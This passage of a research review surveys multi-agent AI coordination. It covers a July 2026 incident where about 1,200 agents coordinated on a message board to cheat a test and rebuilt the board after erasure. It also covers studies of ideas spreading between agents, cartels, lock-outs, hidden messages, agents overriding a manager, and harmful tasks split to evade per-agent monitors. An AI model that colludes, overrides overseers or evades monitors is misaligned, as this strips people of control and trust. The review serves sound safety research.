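Agents can also come to share an aim because they face the same problem, as those with unsolvable tasks did in July. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as they were allowed to reason for longer. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents with the same task formed "exact task teams" to solve it or cheat on it together.

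An aim of this kind lasts only as long as the obstacle, so it is easier to remove than a goal stored in the weights. But a safety test that never presents the obstacle will miss it. Anderson worries about a broader version, in which something in a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository, causes a correlated failure by making every agent that encounters it misaligned.

### Training to work for other agents

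Some members of a group may adopt their aim from other members. OpenAI trains its leading models to create subagents, delegate tasks and exchange information through an official tool. The improvised messaging in training often began with notes an agent had left to aid its memory or test a system, and it occurred even when the official tool was switched off. OpenAI believes that agents had learned from working with the tool that collaboration is useful, and applied that lesson to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

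This explains why the agents made contact, but not why they obeyed one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training models to act as subagents made them more likely to defer to other agents. An agent might then drop its own task because an unfamiliar agent on a message board asks it to, even if it does not share that agent's goal. Deference is unlikely to explain most of what happened in July, since only a quarter of the agents sampled gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack.

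Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, though apparently less seriously. Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way, and says that confirming this would help show where the behaviour comes from. A side effect of subagent training would worry him less than a general strategy that agents had learned because it works. Developers can change a training exercise, but a strategy that helps with almost any hard task may keep reappearing. Deference could also help people regain control, because agents that follow a coordinator's instructions to attack might also follow its instructions to stop.

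### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

An aim can also spread by persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas that prompt agents to pass them on once adopted. The researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. One of the six had instructions to promote a cause and could only message the others. The causes were whale welfare, AI welfare, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people. Another model rewrote the instructions over successive generations to make them spread better. An agent counted as infected only if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the cause.

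Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted it often discussed converting or "purging" the others, although they rarely did anything seriously harmful. In 1 of 20 trials, an agent went as far as sending a command to the cloud service behind its sandbox. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, the ideas seldom spread further.

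The second experiment imitated a large, loosely connected network. Agents met in pairs, and after each meeting they kept only what they had written in their files. If an infected agent converts each agent it meets with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially once infected agents each meet more than 1/p others. For ideas that called for a specific action, such as posting an advertisement or deleting files, agents that had written the idea into the file that shapes their own instructions converted others 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had stored it elsewhere succeeded 17% of the time and would need about six.

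Broader ideologies were harder to preserve over as many as ten successive meetings. Many kept spreading, but their content changed. A message about American dominance became an observation about the agents' chip type and operating system. Another, about AI supremacy, ended with agents waiting for humans to tell them what to do. Some versions lasted longer because they told agents to copy the text exactly. A high infection rate is weak evidence of a common aim, because agents at opposite ends of a network may be passing on different ideas.

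A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection, and agents with the warning sometimes persuaded infected ones to give the idea up. Agents with work to do spread the ideas less, mainly because they got distracted. On an imitation of Moltbook, only one idea spread moderately well, and it spread partly as ordinary malware. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of very successful spread on the real site, and they call the risk real but currently limited. More capable models were not always safer, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action-based ideas as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

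Warnings may not help against influences that agents cannot recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied biases that pass between agents without being stated. They told the first of six agents to favour a certain number. Favouring that number makes the model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand. Each agent then talked to the next in a chain, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. In the lion test, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent about twice as often. The effect was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for only 3 of the 10 animals tested.

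The researchers also gave a chain of three agents 684 questions based on common misconceptions. The first agent answered 70.8% correctly with numbers chosen to make it less truthful, and 71.8% with numbers chosen to make it more truthful. By the third agent, the gap had narrowed to 0.4 percentage points. That gap was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small compared with the drop of about 15 points caused by an openly misaligned instruction. The models were also much smaller than those in the July attack. The link between a number and an animal differs from model to model, so a network of different models would probably interrupt the effect.

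A common aim could begin with one well-placed agent, because how far an influence spreads depends partly on where it starts. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a bias planted in the central agent of a network reached the four agents around it and persisted in the central agent's later decisions. Planting the bias in up to three of the outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent's final decision. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that a single persuasive agent can sway many others that started with different beliefs, partly through messages that other agents relay.

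### Bargains between agents with different goals

Agents with different goals might still agree to help each other. Suppose two AI systems each value control of some resource at 1 and being shut down at 0. If people would otherwise shut both down, each system prefers splitting the resource evenly to being shut down. People who expect AI systems to collude often have bargains like this in mind. They think very capable systems could predict one another well enough to rely on the deal.

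But people can offer deals too. If two systems would split the prize equally and their joint plan has a 20% chance of success, each share is worth only a tenth of the full prize, so a guaranteed offer from people worth more than that would be better. With twenty systems and the same chance of success, each share would be worth a hundredth. People might find it hard to make an offer that an AI system would believe, but the systems have a similar problem with each other. Once people had lost control, the stronger system might take everything, and the weaker one could foresee this.

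There is little evidence on bargaining. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses, Claude agents formed illegal cartels, but they also lied and threatened their rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to particular kinds of training, and Anderson reports that it disappeared when Anthropic omitted that training for Claude Opus 4.8. The Claude agents with conflicting instructions about a codebase often fought instead of compromising. Neither case involved a bargain to resist the people in charge.

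### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that designers can make collusion very difficult even among superintelligent systems. He restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He imagines several AI systems competing to propose plans while others look for faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out, and other systems monitor the work. Whether the systems can collude depends on six conditions, most of which favoured collusion in the July group.

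| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | The group of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Few | Many | About 1,200 |
| Effect of a defector | The rest can carry on | One can ruin the plan | Agents that stayed out made little difference; a report might have |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | About 95% of the attackers ran on one model |
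| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels | Free, through the shared store |
| Dealings | Repeated, with visible actions | A single decision, with little visible | Days of work on an open board |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Yes | No | Mostly, through the board |

According to Drexler, companies have ordinary reasons to choose conditions that hinder collusion. Competing systems produce better proposals, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Any one of those critics might also expose a deception. The systems' combined answers can be trustworthy even if the individual systems are not.

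Sceptics doubt that such precautions would restrain systems far more capable than their designers. Twenty systems that would all do better by cooperating than by informing on one another might find a way to cooperate that nobody had foreseen. But a very capable system would also know that some of the others were there to catch it, and that approaching the wrong one could ruin the plan. Drexler's argument requires only that some arrangements work, whereas anyone who calls collusion inevitable has to show that all of them would fail. But a company needs to know whether its own arrangement works, which it cannot learn from Drexler's argument.

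The proposal mainly concerns systems that answer one question at a time with limited information, so the July attack is not a fair test of it. The attack does show that limits on communication can fail in practice, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Companies also have reasons to choose conditions that make collusion easier. Copies of a model cost little, and training agents to work together makes them more useful. Anderson says that monitors are usually different models from the agents they watch but seldom come from a different family. The July attackers ran on two OpenAI models and still worked together.

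### Whether groups become more ambitious

Anderson, drawing on a post by Hu and Mallen, gives three reasons why groups of misaligned agents will tend to have more ambitious aims than the agents that form them. First, an ambitious goal takes more computing power and access than one agent has, so an agent with such a goal is more likely to recruit others. Second, a group's aim could drift after it forms, because if members occasionally pick up new goals, those with the most ambitious ones have the most reason to win over the rest. Third, developers shut groups down, some by accident, and the groups that survive will tend to be better hidden and more persistent.

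Anderson acknowledges that the July attack gives mixed evidence. Agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, which fits his account of how groups form. But the group kept to its narrow aim of passing the test, with no sign of drift. He also says it is unclear whether ambitious misaligned goals spread more readily than modest ones after accounting for how hard agents try to spread them. The results of Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that they do not, at least in the models they tested, since harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and ideologies often became milder as they spread.

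Even as agents improve, groups could keep forming around aims as small as getting past a missing file or a broken test. Anderson expects that the agents that still get stuck will be the ones with the most ambitious goals. But developers will probably keep setting some impossible tasks by mistake, and better agents won't be able to solve those either.

Selection has a similar gap, because a group can be persistent without wanting anything more than it did at the start. It also works only if later groups inherit something from earlier ones, and the agents that rebuilt the erased message board could have done so only through training. Accounts of the attack will almost certainly enter future models' training data too. Anderson does not expect this to have a large effect, but he thinks repeated incidents could make each generation of models more inclined to form groups than the last.

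## How agents communicate and divide work

Agents that share an aim still have to settle who does what. Threat models assume that agents can do this by sending messages, by reacting to changes others make in a shared environment, or by guessing what the others will do. These methods have different requirements, and defenders would have to disrupt them in different ways. A group also needs some structure, such as an orchestrator or a market, and coordination overhead limits how much it gains from extra members.

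### Messages

Agents can send each other anything that words can express, such as a plan, a password or an objection. To do so, they need a shared channel, a way to find each other, and some reason to believe what they read. A single agent has one record of everything it has seen, while the members of a group have to compress what they know before passing it on, which loses information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss a "coordination tax".

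Agents often leave out the facts that matter most. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

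Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether agents notice false messages. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scout agents, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. People could therefore disrupt some collectives by feeding them false reports, though this would work less well against newer models.

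### Traces in a shared environment

Agents can also coordinate without addressing anyone. Termites build on material that other termites have left, which biologists call stigmergy. Software agents can do the same with files, code or prices. They need a place they can all read and change, and the changes have to last long enough for others to find them. The agents don't have to run at the same time. In July 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. But an agent can't rely on what it leaves to reach a particular recipient quickly, and anyone with access to the shared place can read or remove it.

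Blocking messages between agents may do little to prevent coordination if the agents can still see traces of one another's actions. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. Sellers in such a game normally have a reason to undercut one another. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Removing the listings would have changed how the market worked.

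### Schelling points

Some coordination requires neither messages nor traces. Suppose two players win a prize if they separately choose the same number between 1 and 100. Players who choose at random match 1% of the time. People do better because they tend to choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Such choices are called focal points, or Schelling points after the economist Thomas Schelling.

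In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues put 28 questions of this kind to language models and compared the results with earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured coordination by the chance that two randomly chosen players had given the same answer. If 30 of 50 players give one answer and the other 20 all answer differently, 435 of the 1,225 possible pairs match, so the chance is about 36%. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on subtle cultural cues. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people closed the gap.

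Models from the same family matched each other's choices more often than a mixture of models did, so silent coordination is a more realistic assumption for copies of the same model. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, even though Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the order.

A Schelling point becomes less reliable as a group grows, at least for plans that need every agent. If each agent has an independent 90% chance of choosing the expected option, ten agents all choose it about 35% of the time, and a hundred almost never do. This makes scenarios in which copies behave well until they all turn on people at the same moment, without communicating, less plausible. A plan that needs only most of the copies is much easier to coordinate this way.

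Schelling points can also make it harder to divide work, because they lead agents to do the same thing. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, the researchers asked agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate. Agents that shared a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

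Similar agents do not always cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could talk. The company expects less uniform behaviour outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

### Roles without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether agents can take on different roles without talking. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group.

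Agents that all reason alike do badly at this game. Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents each guess 50. The total is 500, so each agent cuts its guess to 25, and the new total of 250 is too low. The group can keep overshooting and undershooting the target. It does better if some agents keep their guesses fixed while others adjust, and groups of people can reliably solve the game by developing such roles.

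Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Researchers often explain the success of agent teams by saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out. Riedl turned this idea into several measurements. One of them compares how well the group's past predicts its future with how well its members' separate guesses do:

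Group-level information = how well the group's error predicts its next error − the sum of how well each agent's guess predicts that next error

A positive score means the group's behaviour contains information that its members' separate guesses do not. Groups scored above zero under all three sets of instructions, so a positive score alone does not show useful teamwork. When agents were given only the rules, differences between them came from chance and drift. Personas made the differences stable, and telling agents to think about others turned those differences into complementary roles.

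The agents therefore did not form stable roles unprompted. The three kinds of group had similar success rates, so Riedl's results are clearer evidence of a change in how groups worked than of a gain in performance. In preliminary tests with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. These results come from one artificial game, and agents that can exchange messages have easier ways to divide work.

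### Private channels and hidden messages

Agents with a private channel could use it against the rest of their group. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cooperative tasks. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divided up a list of jobs. In others, agents scheduled meetings or managed patients and supplies for a group of hospitals. The researchers could calculate each group's overall score for any set of choices.

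In the main test, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without suggesting any improper use for it. They ran 19 models on the same ten versions of the task, with and without the channel, and measured collusion in two ways. Another AI model read the messages and rated them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5. The researchers also calculated each agent's regret, which is the best reward the agent could have obtained given the others' choices, minus the reward it got. The pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than the other agents' average.

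The private channel raised the message rating by an average of 0.51 points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. It did not reliably raise the pair's advantage, which rose in 11 of the 19 models, since about half would show some rise by chance. Nakamura and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1-mini more extensively and found a statistically significant rise. They had chosen that model because it scored highly in the first test, and they describe the result as exploratory.

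Some of the increase in the message rating may reflect ordinary teamwork. In one message from a private channel, an agent claimed a job and suggested that the two avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. When they told pairs to maximise their joint reward, agents often planned to collude but then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Other pairs gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. A monitor that reads only messages could therefore raise false alarms and miss real collusion.

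An agent's role also affected the outcome. In the hospital task, the researchers told some agents to pursue hidden aims. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved those aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. A few agents that control a shared resource may therefore be more dangerous than a larger group without that control.

Agents might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor could read everything and still miss them. Nakamura and colleagues cite research that trained pairs of models to send and receive such messages. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, note that this behaviour has sometimes arisen unintentionally, when researchers specified a reward badly. These findings show that hidden messages are possible, but not that agents in ordinary use send them.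 The attack on Hugging Face provides no evidence of it either, because the July agents wrote to one another on an open board.

### Four ways to organise a group

The simplest structure is a star, in which one orchestrator gives work to all the other agents and collects their results. In larger groups, the orchestrator can delegate to subagents that direct their own subagents. Agents can also coordinate as equals through a shared board, or buy and sell services in a market.

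These structures require very different numbers of links. If every agent must be able to contact every other, a group of n agents needs n(n − 1)/2 links. For 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the July message board, that is 719,400 links. In a tree, every agent except the one at the top reports to one other, so the same group needs only 1,199.

A star also has 1,199 links, but they all end at the orchestrator, which would need 20 hours to read every report at one minute each. Adding layers of agents spreads this work out. If each agent directs at most ten others, 1,200 agents fit into five levels, and no agent has to read more than ten reports at a time. *SPD-RAG* (2026) mentions a system called MegaAgent in which up to 590 agents cooperated through several levels of delegation.

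Adding layers can lose information because messages pass through more agents. A report from the fifth level travels along four links to reach the top. If each link preserves 95% of what matters, about 81% arrives. A message between two agents at the bottom may travel along eight links, which would leave about 66%.

On a shared board, each agent can write once for everyone, but the total amount of reading grows quickly as agents join. If 1,200 agents each posted one message an hour and read all the others, they would have to do more than 1.4 million readings an hour in total. A large group of equals is therefore likely to develop filters, smaller teams or coordinators, much as the July agents started using personal mailboxes.

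An agent buying a service in a market needs to know only the price and whether the seller is reliable, so it can ignore almost all other agents. Economists use theories of the firm to explain when such trade works better than giving orders. A market requires a means of payment and some remedy when a seller fails to deliver. Prices can draw agents to profitable work, but they don't give the agents a common aim.

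### Why more agents may not help

Even with perfect communication, 1,000 agents would rarely finish a task 1,000 times as fast as one agent, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, which comes from research on parallel computers, gives the largest possible gain:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

Here p is the share of the task that agents can split and N is the number of agents. If p is 95%, then 1,000 agents finish about 20 times as fast as one agent, because 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.00095) ≈ 19.6. Adding more agents cannot raise the speed-up above 20, because one agent must still do the remaining 5% of the work.

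The law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. If each agent adds a delay of 0.01% of the time one agent would need for the whole task, then adding agents beyond a certain number makes the group slower.

| Agents | Speed-up with no coordination cost | Speed-up if each agent adds 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |

In this example, the best size is about 100 agents, and 1,000 agents are slightly slower than ten. How far this limits a threat depends on the task. A criminal group that attacks a thousand separate companies rarely has to wait for one attack to finish before starting another, so its output could grow almost in proportion to its size. A group designing a new weapon might gain much less from adding agents, because each experiment may depend on earlier results.

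Kim and colleagues measured when groups outperform a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and structures, and kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with an orchestrator did 81% better than a single agent. On web browsing, a group of equals did 9% better. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of group did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

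An orchestrator also helped to contain errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately with no check on their results, but only 4.4-fold when an orchestrator could catch mistakes before combining the results.

Extra agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. As models improve, groups may therefore become less useful for the tasks in this study, although people will probably give them harder ones. The fixed budget also put groups at a disadvantage, because each member had less computing power than the single agent. An attacker or company with a larger budget could add agents without giving each one less computing power. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting performance explains only about 37% of the variation between results, but it identified the best structure in 87% of the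 cases they had set aside to test it.

Adding copies of the same model also brings diminishing returns. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the number of identical agents working one after another. The gains shrank as the group grew, and performance could eventually fall. They attribute the decline to coordination costs and not merely to the growing amount of text each agent had to read.

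Copies may also repeat one another's mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many members of a group contribute independent evidence and whether that number has a ceiling. A standard statistical formula shows how a ceiling can arise. If any two agents' errors have correlation r, N agents are worth about N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.1, 1,000 agents are worth about ten. Correlated errors matter when a group votes on an answer or checks its own work, but much less when each member has a separate job.

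### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic compared coordinated and independent agents on a task that is easy to divide. In the coordinated arrangement, 45 agents shared a forum and received identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. In the independent arrangement, each agent searched an assigned section of code alone.

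The coordinated group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with three for the independent agents. But roughly half of the group's flaws came from parts of the projects that the independent agents had no instructions to search. Anthropic's finding that the two methods do about equally well for the same number of tokens applies only to the core code that both searched.

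Coordination therefore did not clearly make agents better at searching a given piece of code. It may have helped them decide where to search, though the experiment cannot separate the benefit of coordinating from the benefit of being free to choose where to search. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either alone. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Unlike the agents in Riedl's game, they could talk and had a long time to work.

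Coordination was harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups were told to form teams, some had assigned roles, and some had a chief executive that gave orders. All the games were bad, and how the groups were organized made little difference.

The choice of model had more effect on how the agents worked together. In groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few of these became part of the game. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 worked extensively on shared files and still had most of their changes accepted. A threat model that assumes agents will get in one another's way may therefore be out of date within a few generations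 of models.

### Groups without a leader

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie et al., 2025) found in simulations that groups of malicious agents did more harm without a leader than with one. Each simulation placed 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones, either to spread false stories on a social network or to commit fraud on a shopping site. In some runs a leader assigned tasks to the malicious agents, and in others the agents watched and imitated one another. The leaderless groups gained more likes and reposts for false stories and made more money from fraud.

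Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to leaderless agents trying more approaches, whereas agents with a leader tended to do the same things. The number of malicious agents also mattered, even when the total amount of malicious activity stayed the same. Adding a single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while groups of more than ten increased it substantially. Each extra agent then added less as the group approached 100.

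The agents mostly ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so these results may reflect the leader's weakness more than the effect of having a leader. The leaderless agents could also recognise posts by other members of their group, which a real group would have to find its own way to do. Both tasks consisted of many small, independent actions, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a leader is least necessary for this kind of task.

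A group of equals has no obvious way to settle a conflict between instructions. The Claude agents that sabotaged one another while converting a program into different programming languages were three instances of the same model, and at first none of them knew about the others. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model it tested. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

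Many truces included a request for a person to intervene. But in several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up. The agent working in the Rust language had looked for rules that seemed neutral but would probably favour it. The contest ended the conflict, but the losing agents had abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement that no person had approved. Greater skill at making peace may also help agents form a collective with its own aims.

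### What happens when the coordinator is lost

These experiments mostly fix a group's structure at the start and do not remove a coordinator partway through. The Hugging Face case also does not settle how losing a coordinator affects a group, so one has to infer this from how each structure works.

| Structure | Tasks for which the evidence favours it | Likely effect of losing the coordinator |
|---|---|---|
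| One orchestrator | Tasks with separate parts whose results somebody has to check and combine | Subagents finish their current work or wait, and nobody combines the results |
| Layers of delegation | Probably larger tasks of the same kind, though there is little direct evidence | Without the top agent, branches continue under old orders; without a middle one, its branch is cut off |
| Equals on a shared board | Wide searches and many small, separate actions | Most agents continue, but disputes and duplicated work may increase |
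| Market | No clear experimental support; in theory, varied work for many buyers | There is no overall coordinator, and buyers can replace a missing seller |

For tasks in which each step depends on the last, the evidence favours a single agent over all four structures.

Groups of equals and markets still depend on shared infrastructure. Removing the message board would damage a group of equals more than removing any one member would, and a market would stop if its payment system failed. But agents may rebuild what they lose. The July agents replaced their first message board within about a day after OpenAI erased it.

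An orchestrator may also be easy to replace. If another instance of the same model can read its plans and records, it can take over with little delay, much as the July board's successor took over from its founder. People trying to stop such a group would therefore have to secure its records as well as shut down its leader. Even then, the remaining agents might continue simple harms such as spreading false stories, although they would find it harder to finish a plan with many steps that depend on one another.

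## Why controlling each agent may not control the group

Making each agent safe does not always make the group safe. It does for some properties. If no agent has any part of a password, the group doesn't have the password either. But a rule that no agent may hold the whole password does not stop two agents from holding half each. An action that is safe for one agent can also be dangerous when many agents take it, just as any passenger on a ferry can safely stand at the rail, but the ferry may tip over if everyone stands at the same one. Anderson argues that many current ways of monitoring, testing and aligning AI systems will not simply carry over from single agents to groups.

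### Agents that would each wait for approval

Corrigibility, for example, may not carry over from individual agents to the group. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contrasts a broad definition of corrigibility, which includes not deceiving people and repairing broken safety measures, with a narrower one. Under the narrower definition, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent or cause the request.

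Researchers often study corrigibility with the off-switch game. An agent is considering an action but does not know how much it would benefit or harm the person in charge. It can act at once, wait for the person's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. If the person always approves good actions and blocks bad ones, waiting is worth 0.5 on average. An unsure agent therefore gains by letting the person decide.

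People make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out how confident an agent must be before it stops waiting. If its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when:

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

β measures how unreliable the person's choices are. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if it expects a higher value and switches itself off if it expects a lower one.

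Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. They call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its own choice alone, and if, in every Nash equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

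An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the difference with two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat and have the same payoffs.

| This system's choice | The other acts | The other waits | The other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system is individually corrigible because when the other is off, it gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. When both are on, it is an equilibrium for both to wait, which gives each system 6. But if one acts, the other gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so it is also an equilibrium for both to act, and the pair is not corrigible. In this game, a system should act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, so mistrust alone could lead both to act.

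In the later version's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, values just inside the range in which a lone agent waits. If both campaigns run, they split a budget. An agent that waits lets the manager choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The first agent therefore expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting if the second waits. Once the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. The only equilibrium is for both to launch, overriding the manager, although each expects to do better if both wait. The first expects 0.39 if both wait and −0.10 if both launch, and the second expects 0.40 and 0.10.

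Neither agent is misaligned in the usual sense, because both want the firm's campaigns to succeed and disagree only about which ones will. Giving them better values would therefore not solve the problem, but taking away their ability to override the manager would.

Whether controlling each agent also controls the group depends on how the agents' actions affect each other. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is. Even a small interaction between the actions' values can break this result. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait if alone. But if the two actions together earn a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects the other to act now contributes 0.55 by acting, so it no longer waits.

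The general theorem proves only that such cases exist. Agrawal and colleagues say they have found the same failure with many other ways of combining actions, but left the details for a longer version of the paper. Their analysis mostly concerns two agents that choose at the same moment, cannot talk, answer to one person and know each other's beliefs. Agents that could talk might agree either to wait or not to wait. The researchers also did not test language models, which may not weigh their options this way.

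### Teams that behave worse than their members

Experimental evidence suggests that groups can lose other good properties. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy of agents acting as managers, specialists and interns wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on US enforcement cases. One task was to propose how a regional bank could increase its profits, which regulators said the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory lending.

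In the other two tasks, a team of programmers built a system, one to recommend news and the other to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Fake news attracted more views, and treating patients cost more than discharging them, so the most profitable choices were also the most harmful.

The main experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, which for the proposals meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. On a seven-point scale, single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that addressed the request. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

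The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not raise ethical concerns, though agents with broad roles did. When an agent did object, the others often ignored it and then stopped including it in their emails. In one programming run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and another agent approved it despite having written a more balanced one. Simple review steps did not eliminate the difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each assumes that another is checking.

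The gap between single agents and teams varied by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but it stayed as large as before in the news task because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. The two GPT models tested showed no consistent gap. Because the researchers designed every task so that profit conflicted with ethics, the results do not show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work. Reorganising the team may not help much, since the gap did not depend strongly on team structure across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents.

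### Harm that no single record shows

A harmful task can be divided into parts that each look legitimate, as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign showed. In *Multi-Agent AI Control*, Makins, Angelini and colleagues built an imitation of an AI company's code and tested monitors against harmful tasks shared among several agents. They found that dividing a task makes monitors less effective if they judge one agent at a time.

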